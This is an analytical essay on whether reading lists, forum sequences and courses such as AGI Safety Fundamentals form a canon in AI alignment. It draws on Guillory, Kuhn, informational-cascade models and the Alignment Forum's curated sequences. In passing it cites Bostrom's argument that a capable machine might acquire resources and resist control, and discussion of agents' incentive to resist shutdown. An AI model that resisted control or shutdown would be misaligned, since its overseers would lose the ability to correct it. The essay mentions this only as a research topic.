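# How reading lists, curated sequences and courses form a canon in AI alignment

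## What the recommended readings are, and what would make them a canon

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and the field that studies it. The field is young, and for most of its history it had no degree programmes or standard textbook. People have instead learned it from recommendations, such as a series of posts near the top of a website's library page, a list that a researcher sends to students, a newsletter that summarises new papers, or the weekly readings of an online course. The people who compile these recommendations may shape what newcomers think the field is about, but most of the evidence on how far this happens is indirect.

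Alignment is part of the wider field of AI safety, whose boundaries are disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should cover all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including bias and breaches of privacy. They observe that people in the field often treat work on those harms as marginal, and add that disciplinary boundaries "shape what researchers are expected to read and engage with". Reading lists probably shape the boundaries too, because a newcomer with no other guide will infer from the list what the field includes.

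### Agendas

Alignment researchers pursue different agendas, or lines of research, each with its own account of the alignment problem and proposed way to solve it. Newcomers soon encounter agendas such as agent foundations, scalable oversight and interpretability.

Agent foundations, a field associated with the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is mathematical and conceptual work on what goal-directed agents are. One of the field's questions, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Agent Foundations*, is how a mind can reason about a world too large to consider in full.

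Scalable oversight is the study of ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. In one proposal, called debate, an AI system defends its answer against challenges from a second system, often a copy of the first. A human who could not have assessed the answer directly then judges which system won.

Interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, by examining the computations that take place between input and output.

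Research agendas differ on what the problem is as well as on how to solve it. The website of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, an annual survey of the field, gives examples. Its entry *Pragmatic interpretability* describes researchers who use lightweight tools on concrete safety problems and have given up on reverse-engineering a whole network. The entry states their aim, explains how the work is supposed to make AI safer, and names some of the people involved. Another page, *Orthodox Problems*, matches agendas to a list of problems. It counts 24 that address the difficulty of specifying human values but only six that address an agent's incentive to resist shutdown or modification. The page notes that its list of problems comes from one particular view of the field. Compiling a reading list involves the same difficulty, because choosing which problems to cover already favours some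 agendas.

### Who recommends what, and to whom

The recommendations come in four kinds. The most visible is the forum sequence, a set of posts that someone, usually their author, has arranged to be read in order. The main host is the Alignment Forum, a site launched in 2018 where anyone can read but only members can post. The AI Alignment Forum's *The Library* separates curated sequences, chosen by the site's staff, from community sequences, and has a link for creating a new sequence. The forum's founders wanted a place for established researchers to discuss current ideas and for "the onboarding of new researchers and contributors", a phrase quoted in the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*.

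Researchers' lists come from individuals or small teams, and range from half a dozen links in an email to very large surveys. The annual survey *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* organizes about 800 links. Its compilers write that they are not specialists in almost any of the work they cover and spent only about two hours on each entry. Inclusion in a list that long is weak evidence of what its makers would tell a beginner to read first, and much weaker than inclusion in a list of ten.

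Newsletter summaries are mostly for people already in the field who cannot keep up with it. The best known is the Alignment Newsletter, which the researcher Rohin Shah started in 2018. A newsletter writer recommends a paper just by summarising it. People can also read the summary instead of the paper, which spreads the summariser's interpretation of it.

Course syllabi are the most directive kind of recommendation. They normally assign readings week by week and separate core readings, which every participant should read, from optional ones. The most prominent example in alignment is AGI Safety Fundamentals, first compiled by Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge. Its participants read on their own and then meet in small discussion groups. Someone who skips a core reading may have to sit through an hour's conversation about it, while nobody notices if they skip a forum sequence or a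 newsletter. This is one reason to expect syllabi to have more influence than the other kinds, though it doesn't show that they do.

### Learning the subject before 2020

Two earlier works came closest to being common reading. One was the LessWrong Sequences, a series of essays that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote mostly between 2006 and 2009. They are mainly about human reasoning, though artificial intelligence is a recurring theme. LessWrong, the public forum to which the Alignment Forum is tied, takes much of its vocabulary from them. The other was *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people might acquire resources and resist control in pursuit of almost any goal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite the book as part of an "influential body of work" on the risks of advanced AI. Both works explain why someone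 might worry about alignment, but neither could serve as a guide to the technical research that followed, most of which now concerns large language models developed after both were written.

Newcomers had to look elsewhere for the research itself, as Jamie Bernardi did before co-founding BlueDot Impact, the non-profit that now runs the introductory course. In *Jamie Bernardi since St John's*, Bernardi recalls spending "four long years" getting to the forefront of the subject and concluding that others needed a faster route. Bernardi has said elsewhere that the standard advice at the time was essentially to read everything on the Alignment Forum or talk to researchers.

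According to Bernardi, the advice to read the forum left people with an unstructured list of blog posts, so each reader had to build a picture of the field from scratch. Amateurs also could not easily tell which posts were good or what they needed to know first, and they lost a lot of time separating the seminal pieces from half-formed ideas. Talking to researchers did not scale, because they had to explain the same basic concepts and recommend the same few posts to every person who called. It also favored confident people, since others feared looking foolish or doubted they were worth an expert's time.

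This is the recollection of one person, who went on to run the alternative. A reader who began studying the subject in 2017 objected that public reading guides already existed then, from MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. Someone else in the discussion had not known that two of the three organisations recommended any material. The exchange weakens the claim that newcomers had nothing to go on, but it also shows that several respectable lists can exist without forming a canon, because nobody can expect others to have read a guide they have never heard of.

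Not everyone agreed that the old way was a problem. Some established researchers had learned the subject by working through the raw material, and they suspected that any serious person could do the same. Bernardi concedes that people willing to do this were plausibly the ones most likely to succeed in research. Readers who each build their own framework waste much effort, but they end up with different frameworks. A good syllabus saves that effort by giving everyone roughly the same framework. Bernardi counts this as one of its chief benefits, on the view that a field forms when people think about a problem in broadly the same terms. Someone who thought the shared terms were mistaken would see that as a drawback.

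### Canons in literature and in science

Here, a canon means the texts that members of a field expect one another, and newcomers, to know. The word comes from a Greek term for a measuring rod and later came to mean a rule or law, according to the literary scholar John Guillory, quoted in Montclair State University's *What is the value of cultural analysis (incl. canons)?*. Critics of the literature curriculum adopted it by analogy with scripture, a body of writing that at some point closes. In *Cultural Capital* (1993), Guillory doubts the analogy because school reading lists change and nobody reads the whole of what people call the canon. He calls the canon an "imaginary totality" that never appears as a complete and uncontested list, in a passage quoted by the U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *Allegories of Multiculturalism* (2013). The blog's writer objects that Britannica's *Great Books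 of the Western World* claimed to be roughly such a list. Alignment has definite lists on dated web pages, which are easy to study, but it is much harder to observe whether people in the field expect their colleagues to have read them.

Guillory also argues that a teacher writing a syllabus begins by selecting texts, not eliminating them, so leaving out a text is not like denying a person the vote. An early version of the alignment course took about five hours a week for eight weeks. Its compiler had to omit nearly everything to fit the readings into about forty hours, so the absence of any one author is poor evidence of hostility.

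Guillory worried more about the title given to the list. Stanford University had taught a course on Western culture, and Guillory thought the title wrongly suggested that its texts shared a position on certain fundamental matters. The same could happen in alignment. If a course assigns an essay on agent foundations and a paper on interpretability in successive weeks, they can look like parts of a single programme even if their authors disagree about what the problem is.

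Guillory also holds that texts get their standing from the institution that teaches them, since schools control access to the kind of knowledge that society rewards. Alignment has no such school system, but its employers could play a similar role. Bernardi reports hearing regularly that the introductory course had raised the level of conversation in job interviews at leading alignment organisations. This is hearsay from a founder of the body that ran the course, so I would not put much weight on it. But evidence of this kind is worth looking for, because a reading list is more than advice if interviewers assume that candidates know the texts on it.

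The classic account for the sciences is Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn used "normal science" for solving puzzles within a framework that researchers take for granted, and "revolution" for the replacement of one framework by another. Textbooks, in this account, pass on the current framework. Scientists have to rewrite them after a revolution, and the new versions hide the revolution by mentioning only the parts of older work that look like steps towards the present view. Kuhn's example is the chemist Robert Boyle. Elementary chemistry texts credit Boyle with the definition of an element, but he was paraphrasing a traditional definition to argue that elements do not exist.

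Kuhn contrasts this training with that in history, philosophy and the social sciences, where students read original works alongside their textbooks and so keep meeting rival solutions that they must weigh for themselves. Students of the natural sciences rely mainly on textbooks until their third or fourth year of graduate work. Kuhn calls this education narrow and rigid, but immensely effective for solving puzzles within the framework.

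By this test alignment looks closer to philosophy than to physics, since its lists mostly assign original posts and papers. But a compiler can still give readers a single account of the field by picking one original paper per topic and putting the topics in order. Some courses have moved closer to the textbook model. *Reflections on Lens Academy* describes an introductory course built around one book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead of dozens of separate readings.

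### What the evidence has to show

Whether alignment has a canon, and whether that canon matters, depends on how much the reading lists agree with one another, how long their choices last, and how much they change what readers believe.

Agreement is the easiest to measure, but also the easiest to read too much into. If ten researchers recommend the same paper, they may have copied one another, or each may have judged it the clearest thing on the subject. Literary critics have argued over the same ambiguity for decades. In *The Ideology of Canon-Formation*, Guillory criticizes the belief that works ought to be canonized because they are good, calling it a "massively resistant tautology". The critic Harold Bloom, whom Montclair State University also quotes, replies that sceptics of this kind need to explain why, if Shakespeare's place is arbitrary, it went to him and not to Ben Jonson. It is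 fair to put the same challenge to anyone who finds the same names on every alignment list and suspects a clique, but counting overlapping titles cannot answer it.

Measuring persistence requires successive versions of the same list. Quality may also explain why a reading persists, because a good introduction can stay good for years. It helps to look at what changed in the field while the reading stayed on the list. Kuhn would expect a field to rewrite its teaching texts when its problems and standards change, and the arrival of capable language models changed the systems that alignment researchers study. A reading that stayed on the list through that change deserves more attention than one that stayed through a year when little changed. If compilers replaced most of their readings every few months, the lists would not amount to much of a canon, even if they agreed perfectly on a given day.

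Belief is the hardest of the three to establish, and a syllabus alone cannot reveal it. Guillory (2021), in *"Flipping" the History of Literary Studies*, points out that a syllabus comes before the class and records what the teacher hopes will happen. T. S. Eliot's syllabus for an evening course during the First World War was enormous, but students were instructed to read only "some of the material indicated". Even people who do the assigned reading may not get their views from it. Bernardi notes that they apply because the subject already interests them, and that most had read a book or a few blog posts about AI safety beforehand, so a graduate whose views match the syllabus may have held them on arrival. To estimate what participants would have believed without the course, a researcher needs to compare them with similar people who did not take it. Surveying the same people before and after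 can show that their views changed, but not what changed them.

Whether reading lists agree is a separate question from whether they shape readers' views. Every list in the field could name the same five papers for a decade without changing readers' opinions, while a single course unlike any other could determine the views of everyone who takes it.

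## Why early recommendations could persist, according to models of copying

People who compile a reading list can usually look at earlier ones, and other groups have copied the introductory alignment syllabus. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of what happens when people learn from one another's choices. These models show how an early recommendation could last without being the best one, and what evidence that would leave, but they cannot show that any particular compiler copied.

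### A cascade between two texts

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) modelled people who choose one after another. Each person has some private evidence about which option is better and can see what earlier people chose, but not why. An informational cascade begins when it makes sense for a person to follow the earlier choices whatever their own evidence suggests. Nobody in the model is irrational or wants to conform. In one example, a journal referee learns that two other journals have rejected a manuscript. The referee has good reason to think worse of it, even though the first rejection may have swayed the second journal's referee in the same way.

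Suppose that compilers choose in turn between two introductory texts, A and B. One is better for beginners, and at the outset each is equally likely to be the better one. Each compiler reads both and forms a private judgement, which is right with probability 0.7. They then combine that judgement with what they can infer from the earlier lists, and follow their own judgement if the evidence is tied.

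The first compiler has only their own judgement to go on, so the first list reveals it. If the second compiler disagrees, there is one judgement each way, and the second lists the other text. The two choices cancel out, leaving the third compiler in the same position as the first. But if the first two both chose A, a third compiler who privately prefers B has two judgements for A and one for B, and will list A anyway. The fourth compiler knows that the third would have listed A in either case, so learns nothing from that list and faces the same evidence as the third did. The same is true for every later compiler, so a cascade starts as soon as one text leads by two lists.

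Taking the compilers in pairs shows how often the process settles on the worse text. Both members of a pair judge correctly with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both judge wrongly with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise they disagree and the process starts again with the next pair. The probability of settling on the worse text is therefore 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%. The outcome usually depends on very few people, since a cascade has begun after two compilers in 58% of cases and after four in 82%. In the original model, people toss a coin when the evidence is tied. This raises the probability of settling on the worse text to about 25%, because two matching choices may then reflect only one judgement and a coin toss.

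Copying still helps the individual compiler, who would be wrong 30% of the time alone, but it makes the group less accurate. If 11 compilers chose without seeing one another's lists, the majority would be wrong only about 8% of the time, and less often as more people joined. With copying, the error rate stays at about 16%, even with a thousand lists. Finding the same text on 11 lists may therefore be much weaker evidence for it than it seems. The chance that the text is the worse one would be about one in 11,000 if all the compilers had chosen it independently, but it is about one in six in a cascade.

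The order in which people choose also matters. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, point out that if everyone knows that the first person is slightly better informed, everyone after that person defers to them. In the example above, everyone would copy a first compiler who was right just over 70% of the time, so the whole group would be wrong almost 30% of the time. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which reduces this problem. Compilers of reading lists follow no such rule, and a field's best-known researcher may well publish the first list.

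Laboratory tests mostly support the model's result for groups. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2025) reviews these tests in *Beliefs and Social Networks* and reports that groups fail to make full use of their members' information. Individuals, however, depart from the model in two ways. Some act on their own evidence when they should follow the others, which helps the people who choose later. Many also fail to discount choices made after a cascade began, which makes the cascade worse.

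Rohin Shah of the Alignment Newsletter has worried about cascades. If they shaped the field's reading lists, compilers who had seen earlier lists should agree with one another more than compilers who had not. Lists should also converge soon after the first few appear, and compilers' privately stated preferences should vary more than their lists do. Dates and acknowledgements on real lists can help test the first two predictions, but the third needs a survey.

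### Reasons, criticism and longer lists

Cascades are less likely with reading lists than in the model, partly because compilers often give reasons for their choices. If people in the model can see one another's evidence as well as their choices, later choosers become almost certain to get the right answer, because they can use every earlier judgement. A compiler who lists A but adds that B seemed clearer gives the next person information that a bare list leaves out.

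Public criticism can also break a cascade, however long it has run. A cascade that a hundred compilers have joined still rests on a margin of two judgements. One published review in favour of B, if it is as reliable as a single compiler's judgement, cuts the margin to one, and the next compiler who prefers B will then list it. Bikhchandani and colleagues modelled 1,000 people whose private evidence is right 75% of the time. The group ends up in the correct cascade 81% of the time if no new public evidence arrives, 86% if one piece arrives on average, and 98% if ten do. They also cite a village in New Mexico where the share of growers using a hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse.

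Much of the alignment literature is on forums where members can post objections, so a pure cascade should not last for many years there. If a text disappeared from several lists soon after a modest critique, that would suggest a cascade had put it there. Another explanation would be needed for a text that stayed on the lists despite serious criticism. This test isn't decisive, because participants in laboratory experiments do not always abandon a cascade when they receive evidence strong enough to break it.

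A compiler can also list both A and B, or make one core reading and the other optional. Finer choices usually reveal more of what the chooser thinks, but a 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues gives an exception. In their example, people choose a point on a scale from 0 to 1, with a penalty that grows with the square of the error. When private evidence was right 70% of the time, adding a single option midway between 0 and 1 made the group less accurate, because the first person chose it whatever their evidence and everyone else followed. Five evenly spaced options worked much better. The equivalent on a reading list would be a text that every compiler marks as optional to be safe, so that nobody learns whether anyone thinks highly of it. The two-text model fits best where reading time is short, as on an eight-week syllabus, because a new core reading then has to replace an old one.

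### Popularity in an artificial music market

Alignment has only one history, so nobody can check whether different early choices would have led to a different canon. In 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts avoided this problem for music by running the same artificial market several times (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*). They invited 14,341 people, most of them from a website popular with teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked.

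A fifth of the participants, the independent group, saw only the names of the bands and songs. Salganik and colleagues divided the rest at random among eight "worlds", where people could also see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. They ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group.

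They measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. Both times, downloads were more concentrated on a few hits in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Songs' success also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

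Both effects were larger in the second experiment, which ranked the songs by downloads instead of showing them in random order. A ranked list may therefore entrench early favourites more than an unranked one. Recruitment also changed between the experiments, and the share of women rose from 36% to 74%. This could account for some of the difference, though the researchers doubt that it had much effect.

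Salganik and colleagues say their result resembles information cascades but is not identical to them. Participants could download as many songs as they liked, so early popularity can matter even when people can choose more than one option. At least half of the participants listened to no more than one song, which suggests that the download counts worked partly by influencing which songs people tried. Newcomers who cannot read everything are in a similar position. But downloading a song was free and a matter of taste, whereas someone who assigns a text to a class has more reason to check its quality.

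An early lead in popularity can fade. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how enough people may choose the better option despite its lower popularity, giving others a reason to choose it too, until it takes the lead. In an experimental music market with 12,207 participants, experimenters inverted the true popularity ranking of the songs. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs regained their popularity.

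Reading lists by compilers who had little contact with one another are alignment's closest equivalent to the separate worlds in the song experiment. If visible popularity matters as much for texts as it did for songs, those lists should share a few outstanding texts and differ widely in the rest. If they match throughout, quality is the more likely explanation. If early leads correct themselves, a text that owes its place to one should become less prominent in successive versions of the same list as compilers get to know the alternatives.

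### Links between researchers

A community can also go wrong by sharing genuine evidence too quickly. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) gives the example of four medical researchers comparing a well-understood treatment with a new one that is actually better. They initially put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment they favour, so only the last two test the new one. In this example, there is a 16% chance that both get mildly discouraging results. If they do, and all four researchers share their results, even the most optimistic lowers their estimate to 46%. Nobody tests the new treatment again, so nobody discovers the mistake. If the optimist had not heard about the other tester's result, their estimate would have dropped only to 56% and they would have run another trial.

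Zollman then simulated small groups with different patterns of communication, running each simulation 10,000 times. In a cycle, each researcher sees only the results of two neighbours. A wheel adds one person who is linked to everyone, and in a complete network everyone sees everything. Groups in a cycle found the better option most often. Groups in a complete network found it least often but were much faster. Among all possible networks of three to six people, those with fewer links tended to be more accurate. Misleading results reach fewer people when there are few links, so somebody is more likely to keep working on the unpopular option until better evidence arrives.

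A syllabus that every newcomer reads is a little like extra communication links between them. If the syllabus includes early disappointing results from a research agenda, a whole cohort may turn away from that agenda at once, leaving too few people to find out whether the results were just bad luck.

It is doubtful how far this worry extends, because Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) showed in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* that the result depends heavily on the settings. They reported that Zollman's simulations gave the old option a 50% success rate and the better one 50.1%. With six researchers, raising the better option to 51% cut the cycle's advantage over the complete network to about two percentage points, and at 53% the advantage disappeared. The advantage was also tiny in large groups. With 100 researchers, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12%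 of runs and the cycle in all of them, but the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

Fewer links therefore help only when researchers are few, data are scarce and the options are hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues argue that a community usually cannot know beforehand whether it is in that situation, and that collecting more data is a better remedy than cutting communication. Across the models, groups still do better if their members disagree for a while before they settle. Zollman now accepts that the value of such diversity depends on how difficult the problem is.

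Alignment's research agendas are hard to compare, so the evidence may well be unclear about which are better. If it is, people who took the same course should abandon unfashionable agendas sooner, and closer to the same time, than people who learned the subject from separate sources. If the evidence is clear, both groups should end up favouring the same agendas, and the course would only get people there faster.

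### The value of a shared vocabulary

Alignment researchers benefit from reading the same texts as each other, which the cascade model does not take into account. People who have read the same text can use its terms with each other without explaining them. A newcomer may therefore be better off reading a slightly worse text that most colleagues know than a better one that few have read.

Bikhchandani and colleagues treat the benefit of doing what others do, such as driving on the same side of the road, as a separate cause of conformity. A convention of this kind becomes harder to dislodge as more people adopt it, while a cascade stays fragile however many people join. A canon that began as a cascade could therefore become harder to dislodge later, once people had based their vocabulary on it.

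The wish to match one's colleagues does harm if it extends from terms to conclusions. In the simulations in *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), researchers share their evidence but also want to act as their peers do, and groups can settle permanently on false beliefs. The paper also cites an earlier argument by Zollman that conformity sometimes helps, because it pools independent samples of data. But two people can use a term from the same essay even if one of them thinks the essay is wrong, and a course can encourage this by assigning a well-known text along with criticism of it.

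Compilers who keep a text mainly for its vocabulary have no reason to hide their motive. Their notes might call the text dated or flawed but add that other people will expect participants to know it. Compilers would probably keep such a text even if its argument were criticized, but start to drop it once researchers stopped using its terms.

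## The Alignment Forum's curated sequences in the site's own record

The most direct evidence of why a text is on a reading list is what the list's compilers wrote about it. The Alignment Forum's staff explained their choices fairly thoroughly when they launched the site on 29 October 2018, but have written little about them since.

### The launch

The team behind LessWrong built the Alignment Forum to replace the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a smaller site MIRI had run for highly technical discussion. Arnold explained in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* that open discussion on LessWrong had helped newcomers get up to speed, but that researchers also had needs a semi-private forum would serve better.

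Habryka (2018) wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that a core goal of the site's design was to make it easier for new people to start technical research. The effort included better introductory content and a way for outsiders to participate. They could comment on the LessWrong copy of any post and hope that a member would promote their contribution to the forum.

In *Introducing the AI Alignment Forum (FAQ)*, Habryka, Pace and colleagues put the membership at about 50 to 100 people and expected it to grow slowly. Some people have criticized this policy. The members were researchers at a handful of institutions, and their collaborators. The post names the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, DeepMind, OpenAI, MIRI and the funder Open Philanthropy.

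The staff arranged three introductory sequences with established researchers. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI wrote *Embedded Agency*. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, put together *Iterated Amplification*, and Rohin Shah, then at CHAI, put together *Value Learning*. The staff planned to release about one post a day and hoped the sequences would become a major part of how people entered the field. They picked these texts before most readers had seen them in that form, not because they were already popular on the site. Later compilers had good reason to think the authors were well informed, and in the cascade model, that is when everyone else defers most readily to the first list.

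The AI Alignment Forum's launch post also reports a survey of people invited to the test version, 34 of whom replied. They rated how often they would want to see each type of content if the site had one post a day, where 3 meant once every month or two, 4 meant once every week or two, and 5 meant a third of all posts. New theoretical research typical of MIRI or CHAI averaged 4.4, new machine-learning research typical of OpenAI or DeepMind averaged 4.2, and informal discussion of research methods and assumptions averaged 4.1. Explanations or summaries of earlier alignment work averaged 3.7, and forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive averaged 2.2.

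The survey had 34 replies and no published measure of spread, so the gap between 4.4 and 4.2 is too small to show that members preferred theory. The lower score for explanation is more informative, but it doesn't mean that members thought explanation unimportant, because the question was about frequency and experts need few introductions. The staff commissioned introductions for newcomers but surveyed members, and nobody asked newcomers what they wanted.

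### What the three founding sequences teach

*Embedded Agency* is about what changes when an agent is part of the world it acts on. *Embedded Agents* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) begins with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He is outside the game, affects it only through the controls, and can in principle keep a model of the whole game in mind without including himself in it. *Embedded Agency (full-text version)* lists four ways a robot in the real world differs from Alexei: it has no clean boundary between inputs and outputs, is smaller than its environment, can reason about itself and improve itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around it.

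They use these differences to divide the subject into four problems. The first is decision theory, which standard accounts treat as picking the input to a function that returns the best output. That breaks down for an agent that can study its own program. Suppose such an agent must choose between $5 and $10, and looks for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it will take the $5, then the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in ordinary logic, because any "if" statement with a false premise is true. An agent that found a proof of that statement first would take the $5, which would make the premise false, so it would reason validly and still get $5 less than it could have.

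The first of the other three problems is how an agent can represent a world that is too big to fit inside it. The second is how an agent that wants to build or become a more capable successor can trust the result, a problem that people who build advanced AI also face. The third is that an agent's parts can "work at cross purposes" (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019). *Embedded Agency* describes these as open problems and offers no training method. On the sequence's page, Garrabrant and Demski call it "one current way of thinking about alignment", a more modest description than its place among three official introductions would suggest.

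*Iterated Amplification* is a training proposal and an early form of scalable oversight. It starts with a person and a weak AI assistant. The person takes a question too hard to answer directly, breaks it into easier ones, gives those to several copies of the assistant and combines the answers. Christiano calls this step amplification, because the person and the copies together can do more than either could alone. In the next step, distillation, developers train a new assistant to produce the same answers as the group, but faster. The person then works with copies of the new assistant, and the cycle repeats. If each question splits into ten, three rounds do the equivalent of a thousand small pieces of work, each simple enough for a person to check.

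In remarks quoted in *jsd's Shortform*, Richard Ngo picked out two ideas that make the proposal promising. One is that an AI system can achieve a lot by imitating people, which is less dangerous than optimizing for a target. The other is that splitting up tasks extends what people can do. Ngo added that neither comes close to a complete solution. The scheme depends on whether hard problems can be divided into pieces that people can judge, and on whether distillation preserves the assistant's good behaviour, since a flaw in one round would become part of the teacher in the next.

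The third sequence, Shah's *Value Learning*, takes its name from an older idea. LessWrong's *Value learning* traces the term to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey, who proposed an agent that would consider many possible sets of values and weigh them by how likely each is to be right. Shah's sequence, which includes posts by several other researchers, is largely about why learning values is hard. An AI system that infers values from behaviour has to separate what people want from how well they pursue it. Someone who lost a game of chess may have wanted to win but played badly, or wanted to lose and played well.

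The difficulty is general. A person can be described as a goal R plus a method of planning that turns R into actions. But three different descriptions fit the same actions: a perfect planner with goal R, a planner with goal minus R that always does the worst thing for its goal, and a creature with no goal that carries out the actions by rote. More observations cannot tell the three apart, so researchers need assumptions about the mistakes people make, and a wrong assumption can lead them to infer badly wrong values.

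Shah then asks whether an advanced AI system needs to pursue a goal. A common argument held that any sufficiently intelligent agent must act as if it were maximizing a utility function. Shah replies that any behaviour maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to everything else, so it does not follow that a system will seek power or resist shutdown. The last part of the sequence covers more limited systems that learn what someone wants in a particular task.

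Someone who read only these three sequences would think of alignment as a conceptual problem about future systems far more capable than existing ones. They would also know that researchers disagreed about how to approach it. Garrabrant and Demski want to understand agents before anyone builds powerful ones, Christiano wants a training procedure that works without that understanding, and Shah doubts that the system has to be a goal-directed agent.

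But such a reader would see almost no experiments, and nothing on examining the inside of a neural network. They would learn little about the language models that later became the field's main subject, since OpenAI had released its first GPT model only a few months earlier. They also wouldn't find a full argument for why advanced AI might be dangerous, because the sequences are mostly written for readers who are already worried.

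### The library page in 2026

By June 2026, the AI Alignment Forum's library page listed 12 curated sequences above 85 community sequences. The table lists the 12 by the date of their first posts. The last column gives each sequence's agenda, or its subject if it has no single agenda.

| Sequence | Author or compiler | Affiliation when written | Began | Agenda or subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Embedded Agency* | Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant | MIRI | October 2018 | Agent foundations |
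| *Value Learning* | Rohin Shah | CHAI | October 2018 | Learning human values |
| *Iterated Amplification* | Paul Christiano | OpenAI | November 2018 | Scalable oversight |
| *Risks from Learned Optimization* | Evan Hubinger and others | MIRI and elsewhere | Mid-2019 | Unintended goals that arise in training |
| *Infra-Bayesianism* | Diffractor, with Vanessa Kosoy | MIRI (Kosoy) | August 2020 | Agent foundations |
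| *AGI safety from first principles* | Richard Ngo | DeepMind until 2020 | September 2020 | The general case for concern |
| *Cartesian Frames* | Scott Garrabrant | MIRI | October 2020 | Agent foundations |
| *2021 MIRI Conversations* | Rob Bensinger | MIRI | November 2021 | Debates with MIRI about the difficulty of alignment |
| *2022 MIRI Alignment Discussion* | Rob Bensinger | MIRI | Mid-2022 | MIRI's case that alignment is very hard |
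| *Conditioning Predictive Models* | Evan Hubinger and others | Anthropic | February 2023 | Safe uses of language models |
| *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* | Stephen Casper | MIT | February 2023 | Interpretability |
| *Cyborgism* | janus | Independent | February 2023 | Research by people working with language models |

Half of the 12 curated sequences have at least one author or compiler who was working with MIRI at the time, and three are on agent foundations. Garrabrant is an author of three. One sequence is on interpretability, and much of it criticizes how other researchers in the area work.

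This group is narrower than one would expect from the forum's list of institutions, but the reason may be who writes sequences more than what the staff prefer. Researchers at OpenAI or DeepMind usually publish papers, while those at MIRI post much of their work on the forum. To find out whether the staff favoured MIRI, someone would have to compare the curated sequences with all the sequences available at the time.

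Curating a whole sequence also means accepting its compiler's selection. MIRI's 2022 collection has 23 pieces, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect failure. Christiano published a detailed reply two weeks later, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. The two posts have almost the same score on LessWrong, 929 and 898 points. Leaving Christiano's reply out is reasonable for a collection of MIRI's own writings, but a newcomer who works through it reads Yudkowsky's argument without the best-known answer to it. The 2021 collection is better in this respect because it consists largely of arguments between Yudkowsky and people who disagreed with him, including Christiano.

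None of the 12 curated sequences began after February 2023. The staff had three at the launch, and the nine they curated later began over the following 51 months. At that rate, about seven more curated sequences would have begun by June 2026. The comparison is rough, because a sequence's start date is not the date the staff curated it, and three of the nine began in the same month.

The page gives no dates or history of changes, so it does not show when the staff added each entry or whether they removed any. The nearest thing to an earlier version is the library on LessWrong, which shares its software and database with the forum. In May 2025 that library had at least nine of the forum's 12 sequences, in the same order the forum used a year later. It also had *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, a series of philosophical essays that Joe Carlsmith began in 2024, which was not among the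 forum's 12.

New sequences continued to appear. The first entries in the community list, which sits below the curated one on the June 2026 page, include *AI Control* by Fabien Roger, on how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, and a research agenda from Benjamin Hilton. Joar Skalse, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, has a newer sequence there on the theory of reward learning. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, also in the community list, covers the same subject as a curated sequence and, judging by its title, would suit a beginner better.

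The staff also left out introductions while they were still adding to the upper list. In 2022 Steven Byrnes completed a series for non-experts on the safety of AI that works like a brain. It was as long as a 300-page book, Byrnes noted in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, and ended with seven open problems for readers to work on. Byrnes has since revised it, according to *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. The staff never added it to the 12 sequences in the upper list, though they did add MIRI's collection from the same year.

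### No published rule

The staff do not appear to have published any rule for choosing curated sequences. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, from 2021, has detailed rules for submissions and membership. Non-members who submit a post or comment get a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if it is rejected. Before someone becomes a member, several existing members should be excited about their work. An independent board with representatives from major alignment organisations oversees major decisions, but it is unclear from the FAQ whether choosing sequences counts as one.

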